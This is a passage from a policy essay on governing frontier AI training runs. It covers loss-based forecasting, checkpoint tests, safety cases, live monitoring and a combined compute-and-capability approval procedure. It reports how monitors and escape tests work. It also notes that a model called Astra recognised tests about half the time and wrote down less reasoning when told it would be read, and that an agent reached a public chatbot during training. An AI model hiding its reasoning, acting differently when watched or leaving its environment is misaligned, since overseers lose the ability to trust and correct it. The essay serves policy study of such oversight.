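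Anthropic's announcement is some evidence against the suspicion that companies will always avoid finding out whether their models have met a threshold. The company invited METR in and declared the threshold met nine days before its shares began trading. But it had a reason to be open, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. Declaring the threshold met also committed Anthropic to little beyond outside review and measures it was already planning. If the consequence had been a ban on training the next model, the company would have had far more reason to decide that 1.9 fell short of the threshold of 2.

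## Judging a model's capability before it is trained

All of these tests need a trained model, which a regulator doesn't have when deciding whether the invented developer may train a successor to its current model. The developer can still forecast the successor's abilities from the planned compute or from smaller versions, and testers can examine checkpoints during the run. The regulator can also test the current model and allow for how much the next one will probably improve. These methods are all less reliable than testing the finished model, and they tend to underestimate the successor.

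### From compute to prediction error

Forecasts usually start from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that its developer kept out of the training data. The log-perplexity that OpenAI publishes is the same quantity. When engineers train models of different sizes with the same methods, loss falls smoothly as compute rises, roughly as

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is the training compute and E is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, since nothing can predict text perfectly. A and α determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it falls. Engineers estimate all three from small models and then calculate the loss of a large one.

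Suppose the invented developer trains small models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and gets losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. If E is 0.60, the rest of the loss is 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32, so it falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. On this curve the successor, with 4.5×10^25 FLOP of pre-training, will have a loss of about 0.82.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success of this method. The company fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from its internal codebase.

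But the curve holds only for one set of methods. Outsiders usually see a series of released models whose methods changed from year to year, which is much less regular. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the first line would have expected about a seventh of the improvement that followed. The second line covers less than a year, so it could also mislead.

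In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. The company's engineers could anticipate both, unlike outsiders who had only the earlier trend to go on. A regulator who wants a forecast therefore needs the results of the developer's small training runs.

Expert judgement didn't provide a reliable forecast either. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated 1.9 times, though its uncertainty range starts at about 1.3.

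### From prediction error to ability

A regulator can't tell from a forecast loss of 0.82 whether the successor will be able to automate research. OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and use chain-of-thought reasoning well at about 0.91. Below 0.8 they acquired what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. He stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels.

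Pachocki expects more such abilities as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the old rate. It also isn't certain that falling loss causes these abilities, because, as thezvi points out, many things about these models were improving at the same time as the jump in mathematics.

Part of the difficulty comes from how testers score a task. Suppose a research task has 50 steps, the model has to get every one right, and each tenfold increase in compute halves its error rate per step. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes errors at different steps are independent.

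| Training compute in FLOP | Error rate per step | Tasks completed | Natural logarithm of the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^21 | 20% | 0.001% | −11.2 |
| 6×10^22 | 10% | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 6×10^23 | 5% | 8% | −2.6 |
| 6×10^24 | 2.5% | 28% | −1.3 |
| 6×10^25 | 1.25% | 53% | −0.6 |

The error rate falls steadily, but the two smallest models complete almost no tasks, and the completion rate then rises from 8% to 53% over the last three rows. The logarithm of the completion rate shows a steady trend, with its magnitude roughly halving at each step. A tester who could measure the two smallest models' completion rates accurately could therefore have predicted the largest model's rate.

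OpenAI used this logarithm for GPT-4. Before training ended, its researchers registered predictions of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for problems where the researchers could estimate the success rates of several smaller models. But the researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, and the hardest tasks usually matter most to a regulator.

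Some trends also change direction. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was worth taking, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did better. A forecast from the earlier trend would have underestimated GPT-4.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) handles the hard problems by having a small model try repeatedly until it succeeds, which gives a measurable success rate where an ordinary test gives zero. In the table's first row, one success would take about 70,000 attempts. That many attempts are feasible for a short program that a computer can check, but not for a research task that takes a week.

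The method's HumanEval predictions were less accurate for the second of two series of models, though they improved when the researchers estimated each problem separately. Some problems distorted the results because large and small models solved them about equally often, mainly by chance.

The researchers also used the loss on the correct answers to help predict success on hard problems. In the second series, the slope linking the two was 0.23 on HumanEval, 0.43 on a task of identifying films from emoji, and 0.96 on a task about dates. The same change in loss therefore corresponded to about four times as large a change in predicted success on the dates task as on HumanEval. A forecaster would need a separate estimate for each dangerous ability, and could make one only for abilities that someone had already thought to test.

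*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. A forecaster has to predict these as well as the probability of the right option. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 20% and its most probable wrong option 25%, so it answers wrongly. A forecaster correctly predicts that a larger model will give the right option 30%. The larger model will answer correctly if its most probable wrong option gets 20%, but not if that option gets 35%.

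Researchers disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of all-or-nothing scoring. Both descriptions fit the 50-step example. The model improves gradually, and a regulator with the right measure could have predicted the ability. But an attacker who gets 49 of the 50 steps right still fails to break in, so the danger arrives quickly. Real tasks are also harder to forecast than this example, because real models can notice and correct their own mistakes. If larger models become much better at this, a forecast that assumes independent errors will underestimate their abilities.

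### What reinforcement learning changes

The scaling laws that Heim and Koessler rely on describe pre-training. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed. Over the same period, the programming tasks that the models could complete grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours long, according to figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A regulator who forecast ability from loss alone would have missed this roughly 90-fold increase.

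The change also made forecasts based on test scores unreliable. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to the history of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Progress on three of the measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, and a forecaster with only earlier data could not have accounted for that.

Reinforcement learning also gives the developer more choice about which capabilities improve, because engineers pick the tasks, whereas in pre-training every model learns to predict text. If the hypothetical developer uses its 1.5×10^25 FLOP on AI research problems, the successor will probably be better at AI research than if it had trained on customer service, even with the same total compute and pre-training loss. The regulator would need to know the planned mix of tasks to make a useful forecast, and the developer can change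 that mix during training.

### Training smaller versions first

The regulator could require the developer to train a series of small models with the successor's exact methods, including its reinforcement learning, and test each one. Runs using a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the successor's compute would take about 6.7×10^24 FLOP in total, or 11% of the successor's compute. They would occupy the same cluster for 11 days and cost about $4.7 million at the price used earlier. That is a modest cost for better evidence, though the 11 days don't include the time needed for testing.

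OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it was concerned about Astra's cyber capabilities. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the model acts as its developers intend). The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*. A developer can therefore delay a large run in practice to do smaller ones first, at least for a few weeks.

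OpenAI's problems continued. In September, within a month of the restart, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, though not necessarily in the run that OpenAI had held back. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links this and other incidents to the company's next pause.

Small versions mislead most when a new method helps only at large scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a tester who assumed that the gain measured at the small size stayed constant would underestimate the large model's effective compute by a factor of 3.6. Training at several sizes helps because the tester can see the gain growing. However, the most informative small run is also the largest and most expensive, and the gain may still change over the last tenfold increase in scale.

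Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it needs some successful attempts to reward. A small model that completes one task in 70,000 provides almost none, while a larger one that completes 8% can improve quickly. The small model's failure to learn a task is therefore weak evidence of whether the successor will learn it.

### Testing the model during training

Testers can replace part of the forecast by measuring the successor itself at checkpoints during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies typically plan tests during training as well as before and after deployment. A policy that includes tests during training has to define how often they happen, and Anthropic's second policy set the interval at a fourfold increase in effective compute.

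If algorithms have become three times as efficient since the hypothetical developer trained its current model, the successor will end up with six times as much effective compute. At a steady rate of training, the successor matches the current model's effective compute on day 17 of 100 and reaches four times that amount, where the rule requires a test, on day 67. If the rule used a sixfold interval instead, the test would fall on the last day. The fourfold test would also fall on the last day if algorithms had only doubled in efficiency.

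Such wide intervals suit a developer that makes large jumps, but a successor with only twice the raw compute needs narrower ones. Tests at every 1.5-fold increase would fall on about days 25, 38, 56 and 84. Having to stop for a week at each test would add four weeks to the run. If the developer kept training instead, the testers would always be judging an earlier version of the model.

A test on day 67 would also fall within pre-training, which takes up three quarters of the successor's compute, before the model has learned to reason at length or use tools well. Reinforcement learning greatly improved DeepSeek's R1-Zero at mathematics while raising its total compute only about 1.2-fold, so neither a fourfold nor a 1.5-fold interval would have required a test during it. Anthropic's policy partly allowed for this by also requiring an assessment after six months' worth of post-training improvements,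 but a rule for successors should probably set separate, closer intervals for reinforcement learning.

Testers can briefly post-train a checkpoint to estimate what the finished model might be able to do. For the invented successor, the full reinforcement learning stage would occupy the whole cluster for 25 days, so testers would have to use a shortened version and add a margin for any capabilities it fails to bring out. The test would also come late in the run, when stopping is harder. By day 67 the developer would have spent about $28 million of its $42 million, and a regulator who stopped the run then would face much more resistance than one who refused permission at the start.

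A limit on loss would be easier to apply during training. The developer could use small runs to forecast when the successor would reach the limit, then monitor its loss and stop training if the loss fell too far. An error in the forecast would change only the stopping date. The limit would not control the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds later, and Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements.

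Regulators would first have to make the figures comparable. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and long tokens are harder to predict than short ones, so the average error per token depends partly on how the text is divided. When Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, it avoided this problem by using OpenAI's way of dividing text. It also used OpenAI's test data, with permission, and the result was close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as suggesting that other companies might have to report the error per byte of text instead. They would also need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

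Even comparable figures would leave some doubts. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. The regulator might also mistake smaller reductions in loss for a slowdown in capability. Pachocki notes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this data, and that as models approach it, smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

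### Testing the current model

The regulator could avoid most of these problems by testing the developer's current model and using the result to decide whether to limit training of the next one. It would be testing a finished model, and could still decide before the successor's training starts. It would need a safety margin, because the successor will be more capable than the model tested.

If a measured capability doubles at regular intervals, then

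expected capability = measured capability × 2^(lag / doubling time)

The lag is the time between completing the current model and completing its successor. Suppose the current model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and the successor will be ready eight months later. If task length doubles every four months, it will double twice during the lag, so the successor's expected task length is 3 × 2^2 = 12 hours. METR's January 2026 estimate of a doubling every 89 days gives 2.7 doublings and about 20 hours.

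A regulator can also use the formula in reverse. If the law bans any successor that can do a 40-hour task, the table shows how high the current model can score before the regulator must refuse permission to train the successor. The first row uses METR's longer-run trend from 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Expected length for a 3-hour model | Highest permitted score for the current model |
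|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2-fold | 6.6 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 4-fold | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 89 days | 6.7-fold | 20 hours | 6 hours |

The hypothetical developer could train its successor under any of these assumptions. If the successor scored 12 hours as expected, and the next model was also due eight months later, the regulator would have to refuse permission to train that next model unless it still accepted the seven-month figure.

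Errors in the test carry over into the forecast. Lee reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. With an eight-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the expected length for a successor is 48 hours, with an interval from 20 to 264. The regulator could therefore allow or forbid the run on the same evidence. The measurement error matters far more here than whether the doubling time is four months or 89 days, which changes the forecast by a factor of only 1.7.

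A single model can also depart from the trend. Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, whereas a four-month doubling time would have predicted a rise of about 40% in that time. If the pace doubled just after the test, the doubling time would fall to two months and the 3-hour model's successor would reach 48 hours.

The formula also gives the same answer whether the successor uses twice the compute of its predecessor or ten times as much. If task length depends on effective compute, this can be roughly corrected. Suppose effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year while task length doubled every four months. Effective compute then grew by a factor of about 2.3 for each doubling of task length. With twice the raw compute and eight months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, the hypothetical successor has 4.2 times the effective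 compute of the current model, which suggests a task length of about 10 hours. With ten times the raw compute, the figure would be about 38 hours. The calculation is crude, but it shows why a regulator should ask for the training plan before choosing the margin.

The regulator also has to test the developer's best internal model, since the public one may be months behind. If it tested only public models, a developer could keep permission to train by not releasing its strongest one.

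### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 depend less on an exact forecast. They ask staff to argue that a training run will stay safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI applies the idea to a system that is still in training.

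OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, the team must show in its documentation that the training itself doesn't reward bad behaviour. It must check the training tasks, both automatically and by hand, for flaws that let a model score highly by cheating, and should track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should set levels of test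 awareness at which a run may not proceed, and that automated graders shouldn't see the model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide it.

Next, the team has to show that the model can't get out of its test environment. Staff should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack that environment and find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. Finally, the team needs live monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

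Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a problem discovered later, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

These requirements deal with safeguards, so the team doesn't need to know exactly how capable the model will become, but whether a safeguard is adequate still depends on the model's capability. A test environment that can contain a model able to do 3-hour tasks may not contain one that can do 20-hour tasks, and before the run the team can only test it on older models. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested.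 Reassuring results from an early checkpoint could therefore be weaker evidence of safety by the end of the run.

Monitoring can make up for some of this. Help Net Security describes OpenAI's monitoring system from August, with which the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It can catch a model that has become more capable than forecast if the model misbehaves in a way the monitors recognise and an alert within 30 minutes comes soon enough.

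The guidelines also leave out pre-training. The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or external deployment. The hypothetical developer could therefore complete 4.5×10^25 of its 6×10^25 FLOP before it had to write anything. Leaving out pre-training may be defensible, because a model that only predicts text takes few actions of its own. But it is a large gap in a rule about successors, because pre-training accounts for most of the successor's compute and produces the loss from which Pachocki expects new abilities.

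OpenAI says it has begun to put the idea into practice. Bu reported in September that the company was introducing the guidelines internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. According to the post, these requirements slow its releases.

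On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models during training and internal use. They will have access to material such as checkpoints and training data. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

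thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September, which was the same access as employees have. The reports should still show whether some of the claims in a safety case hold up, though they will come out months after the decisions to train.

OpenAI would like other developers to follow its example. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, proposes a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and InfoCom notes that the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. For now, everyone who can veto an OpenAI training run works for OpenAI, and each veto weakens the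 company's position against its competitors.

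## Combining compute and capability in one rule

A law can use a compute threshold for one decision and a capability threshold for another. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify the models that need closer scrutiny, and capability tests to decide whether a developer needs more safeguards before going ahead. Ideally, they would base the decision about safeguards directly on risk, as American aviation rules do when they allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this, so they would use the estimates mainly to set the capability threshold. The regulator would first state how much harm is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would probably cause more than that.

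They explicitly say that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. But they also count starting a large training run as a risky activity, and the model whose capability should decide this doesn't exist yet when the run starts.

A rule can still use compute and capability for separate purposes if the developer's current model stands in for its successor. The current model's capabilities then determine whether training may start, with a safety margin for the improvement between the two models. Compute also helps set that margin, since a larger training run needs a wider one. This approach does not work for a developer that has no current model, because the regulator then has only a training plan and any small test runs the developer has done.

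### A procedure for one training run

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how a slowdown would work and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first. The table gives an invented example of a procedure they could write, with most of its parts taken from existing laws, bills and company policies. It assumes that lawmakers want to control any model that succeeds half the time on AI research tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.

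| Step | Who acts | On what evidence | By when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer | A training plan with the compute for each stage, the starting weights and the reinforcement learning tasks | 60 days before training | The regulator opens a file |
| Test of the current model | Outside testers | The score of the developer's best internal model, plus a margin | 30 days after notice | Training may start if the successor's forecast is below 20 hours; otherwise the developer needs approval |
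| Approval, if needed | The regulator | A safety case, security checks and results from small versions | The planned start date | Permission, permission with conditions, or refusal |
| Checkpoints | Outside testers | Tests after each 1.5-fold increase in compute, and more often during reinforcement learning | Within a week of each checkpoint | Training stops at 20 hours until the regulator approves the rest |
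| Finished model | Outside testers, then the regulator | Full tests with the developer's own tools | Before the model helps with research on its successors | Free use below 40 hours; use only with approved safeguards above that |

A developer has to give notice if its planned total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute total includes what was used to train any weights the developer starts from.

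The regulator makes two forecasts of the successor's task length and uses the higher one. The first extends the trend in task length over time, and the second adjusts for planned compute. The invented developer's current model can complete 3-hour tasks, and the forecasts for its successor at 6×10^25 FLOP are about 12 and 10 hours. Training may therefore start without approval.

Setting the approval threshold at 20 hours allows for the forecast to be wrong by a factor of two. That margin is narrow, since the top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. To allow for an error of that size, the regulator would have to require approval at about 7 hours, and the hypothetical successor would then need approval too. The 20-hour threshold is defensible here only because two more rounds of testing follow.

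Both thresholds are also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR's measurements became unreliable. Testers would need longer tasks before they could apply either one with much confidence. Lawmakers should probably leave the choice of test to the regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends that lawmakers provide ways to replace the metric as well as update its value.

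Some public bodies already do this kind of work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as evaluators of abilities related to autonomous AI research. The testing burden is also lighter than it appears from the table, because a developer can use the test of one finished model as the current-model test for the next run. An established developer would need a new test only if it had improved its model since the last test, for instance with better tools.

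The last test could take place during a waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted. The company's 14-day wait exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dario Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend. Lifland and colleagues suggest a version without a capability test, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A date is much easier to check than a test score, but this rule would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones and allow companies to use either kind after nine months.

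### Five cases under four rules

The combined procedure is more complicated than a single threshold, so it should make fewer mistakes. The five invented cases below compare it with three simpler rules: a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers only, and a capability test of the finished model. A large developer is one whose revenue or spending exceeds the figures used for notice. Under every rule, a model that crosses the threshold needs approval, and a model counts as dangerous if it reaches 40 hours.

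- **The invented successor.** A large developer trains it with 6×10^25 FLOP. The forecast is 12 hours, but research speeds up just after the test and the finished model manages 48.
- **A specialised model.** Another large developer, whose current model also took 3×10^25 FLOP and manages 3-hour tasks, spends 3×10^26 on a model of protein structures. It is useless for AI research.
- **An old base model.** A large developer whose best model manages 8-hour tasks takes a different, older model, pre-trained with 4×10^24 FLOP, and spends as much again on reinforcement learning. The result manages 45 hours.
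- **A distilled model.** A small company spends 2×10^24 FLOP training a model on the outputs of a much stronger one. It manages 42 hours.
- **A newcomer.** A start-up with no revenue and a research budget of $300 million trains its first model with 5×10^25 FLOP. It manages 45 hours.

| Case | Fixed 10^26 | 10^25 for large developers | Test of the finished model | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
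| Invented successor, dangerous | Misses it | Catches it before training | Catches it after training | Lets training start; catches it at a checkpoint or at the end |
| Specialised model, harmless | Holds it up | Holds it up | Clears it | Holds it up until the regulator has read the plan |
| Old base model, dangerous | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it after training | Requires approval before training |
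| Distilled model, dangerous | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if anyone tests it | Misses it |
| Newcomer, dangerous | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it after training | Requires approval before training |

The fixed threshold of 10^26 gives the wrong result in all five cases, but the cases are meant to be difficult and don't show how often each mistake would happen. If the successor had come out at 12 hours, as forecast, the 10^26 threshold would have correctly exempted it, and the 10^25 threshold would have delayed a harmless model.

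The threshold for large developers misses the old base model because its total is only 8×10^24 FLOP, and misses the newcomer because the company is exempt. The combined rule covers both, the old base model because of its developer's size and the newcomer because of the compute threshold. The developer with the 8-hour model has to get approval because its next model, due eight months later, is forecast to reach 32 hours. A forecast from compute alone would have been far too low because the run relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

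Testing finished models gives the right answer, provided that somebody runs the test and it works. It also happens early enough to stop a new model from helping to build the next one. But it can't prevent harm during training or in the developer's own experiments. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began before any rule about finished models would have applied. A regulator also can't test every model, and any filter based on compute or company size will miss a small company's distilled model.

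The combined rule misses the distilled model for this reason. Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering every student model of a large teacher model. That would work for a company that discloses where its data came from, but a company that copied a rival's model without permission would be unlikely to report it.

The specialised model needs approval because its tenfold increase in compute raises the forecast to 38 hours. This mistake should be corrected quickly, since the plan shows that the training data are protein structures. The rule makes a more serious mistake with the invented successor by letting its training start. Testers are most likely to notice in the last quarter of the run, when reinforcement learning brings out most of the model's ability to do research. If they miss it then, they can still catch it only when they test the finished model.

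### Redirecting research instead of stopping it

Crossing a threshold does not have to lead to a refusal. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI research. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), which proposed one way to do this.

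The proposal applies to research activities, not individual models. The government and companies would work out which kinds of automated AI research probably pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them in advance. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the evaluation centre in the Commerce Department, to write guidelines that include the risk thresholds, the human oversight required, and plans for keeping companies commercially viable during the move.

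Such a rule would close a gap in the combined procedure, which regulates training runs and finished models but not the experiments that produce better algorithms. The economic loss should also be smaller than under a halt, because the chips could still be used productively.

Fist and colleagues do not think automation already justified this in August. Under their proposal, crossing a threshold would prompt officials to consider a reallocation but would not trigger one automatically. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They worry that the government might regulate badly and that a slowdown could delay medical and economic benefits. They were also unsure how much automation would speed up AI. Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend since its Mythos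 models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

METR estimated in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which weakens this last doubt. Whether slowing down is worth the drawbacks also depends on how dangerous faster progress would be and how well officials would manage it.

The proposal has no threshold figures yet, and officials may have trouble getting the evidence to set them. The Institute for Progress lists useful measurements, such as how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI, but opposes a legal duty to disclose them publicly. It would limit legal duties mostly to risk management and incidents. A company close to a threshold would then have good reason to stop publishing the measurements. CAISI staff working inside the companies, which the think tank also recommends, might still see them, but only if the companies let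 the staff in or Congress requires them to.

One option from Lifland and colleagues combines the two measures more tightly. The law would set minimum shares of computing for particular uses, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by using it to get ahead. The government would measure the capability of the best models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

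With those shares, the invented developer could use only 2,500 of its 50,000 chips for everything else. Training the successor takes 17,500 chips for 100 days, so with 2,500 chips it would take 700 days and leave none for other research, which is close to a halt in practice. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a milder limit, holding capabilities work to 15% of each company's computing from January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They expect that governments would need the year to prepare something stronger.

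### Objections to combining the measures

The 60 days of notice mostly overlap with the hypothetical developer's preparations, but stopping at checkpoints would add four weeks to its training run. A 60-day wait before research use would bring the total delay to about three months. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called his own company's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

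A law that slowed all American developers equally would leave their order unchanged, so the more serious worry is about developers abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely, by training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. It predicts that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing or automated research. It would lose little by delaying public releases, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. These are one analyst's estimates, but they suggest that the United States could delay for three months and still keep a lead. Lifland objects that such a delay is too short,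 because reducing the risk to a very small level will take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible.

Some critics distrust the official who grants approval more than they distrust the developers. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan and expects the large companies to write the rules and keep others out. Even supporters of the employees' statement have concerns. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hopes the resulting controls won't become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one.

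Discretion is easier to limit in a combined rule than in one based directly on risk. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a law that caps each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. They think such a regime would be ideal if governments could run it well, but say it would be less robust to official malice or incompetence than the other regimes they discuss, because risk assessment is so subjective. The monthly limit is also less strict than it sounds, since a company that stayed at it for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

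A written test score leaves officials less to decide. Koessler and colleagues describe how industries combine two thresholds, allowing an activity freely below the lower one, with conditions between the two, and not at all above the upper one. Under the combined procedure, officials have discretion only above 20 hours, and lawmakers could narrow it further by requiring them to publish their reasons and by allowing appeals. Officials also have discretion when there is no written rule. In June, for example, the White House held back GPT-5.6 without any published standard.

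Much of the evidence would still come from the companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that any requirement for risk reports could be hard for a determined company to game. He says that Anthropic already writes one document for California's law and another "for real". Companies could also misreport how much compute they use, so Dean and Larsen want auditors to check it.

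Two measures help somewhat here because the regulator can compare them. If the hypothetical developer declares 6×10^25 FLOP and the finished model manages 48 hours instead of the expected 12, either the developer has found much better methods or it has left something out of its plan. The regulator can then ask to see the methods, which it would have no reason to do with a single threshold. The comparison wouldn't expose a developer that hid both its computing and its best model. An inspector would need access to the company's internal systems to detect that.

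Whether two thresholds are easier to evade than one depends on how the law combines them. If the law applies only to models that cross both, a developer can avoid it by staying under either one. If crossing one is enough, the developer has to stay under both, but the law also covers more harmless models. Under the combined procedure, either compute or company size can trigger notice, but the developer needs approval only if the capability forecast is also high.

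This makes notice the step developers are most tempted to evade. Suppose developers give no notice for 10% of dangerous models, and the tests of the current model, the checkpoints and the finished model each miss the danger 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three tests fail for only 2.7% of the dangerous models that do enter the procedure. In total, about 12% of dangerous models get through, and most of them were never tested. The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since a developer that elicits capabilities poorly in one test will probably do so in the next. Even so, lawmakers should keep the threshold for notice low and the paperwork light, because later tests can't catch a model that never enters the procedure.

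### When the evidence is missing

Sometimes there will be no usable test result by the deadline, so the law has to say whether the developer may go ahead. Allowing the developer to proceed puts the risk on the public while the company keeps the profit. The burden of a delay would fall on the company, its customers and anyone else who would have benefited from the model.

OpenAI was cautious with Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out a Critical capability. But *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that outside testers told the company they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. About half the time, Astra recognised that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. Rodriguez blames competition, since a company that holds back for a week may lose customers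 and researchers to its rivals.

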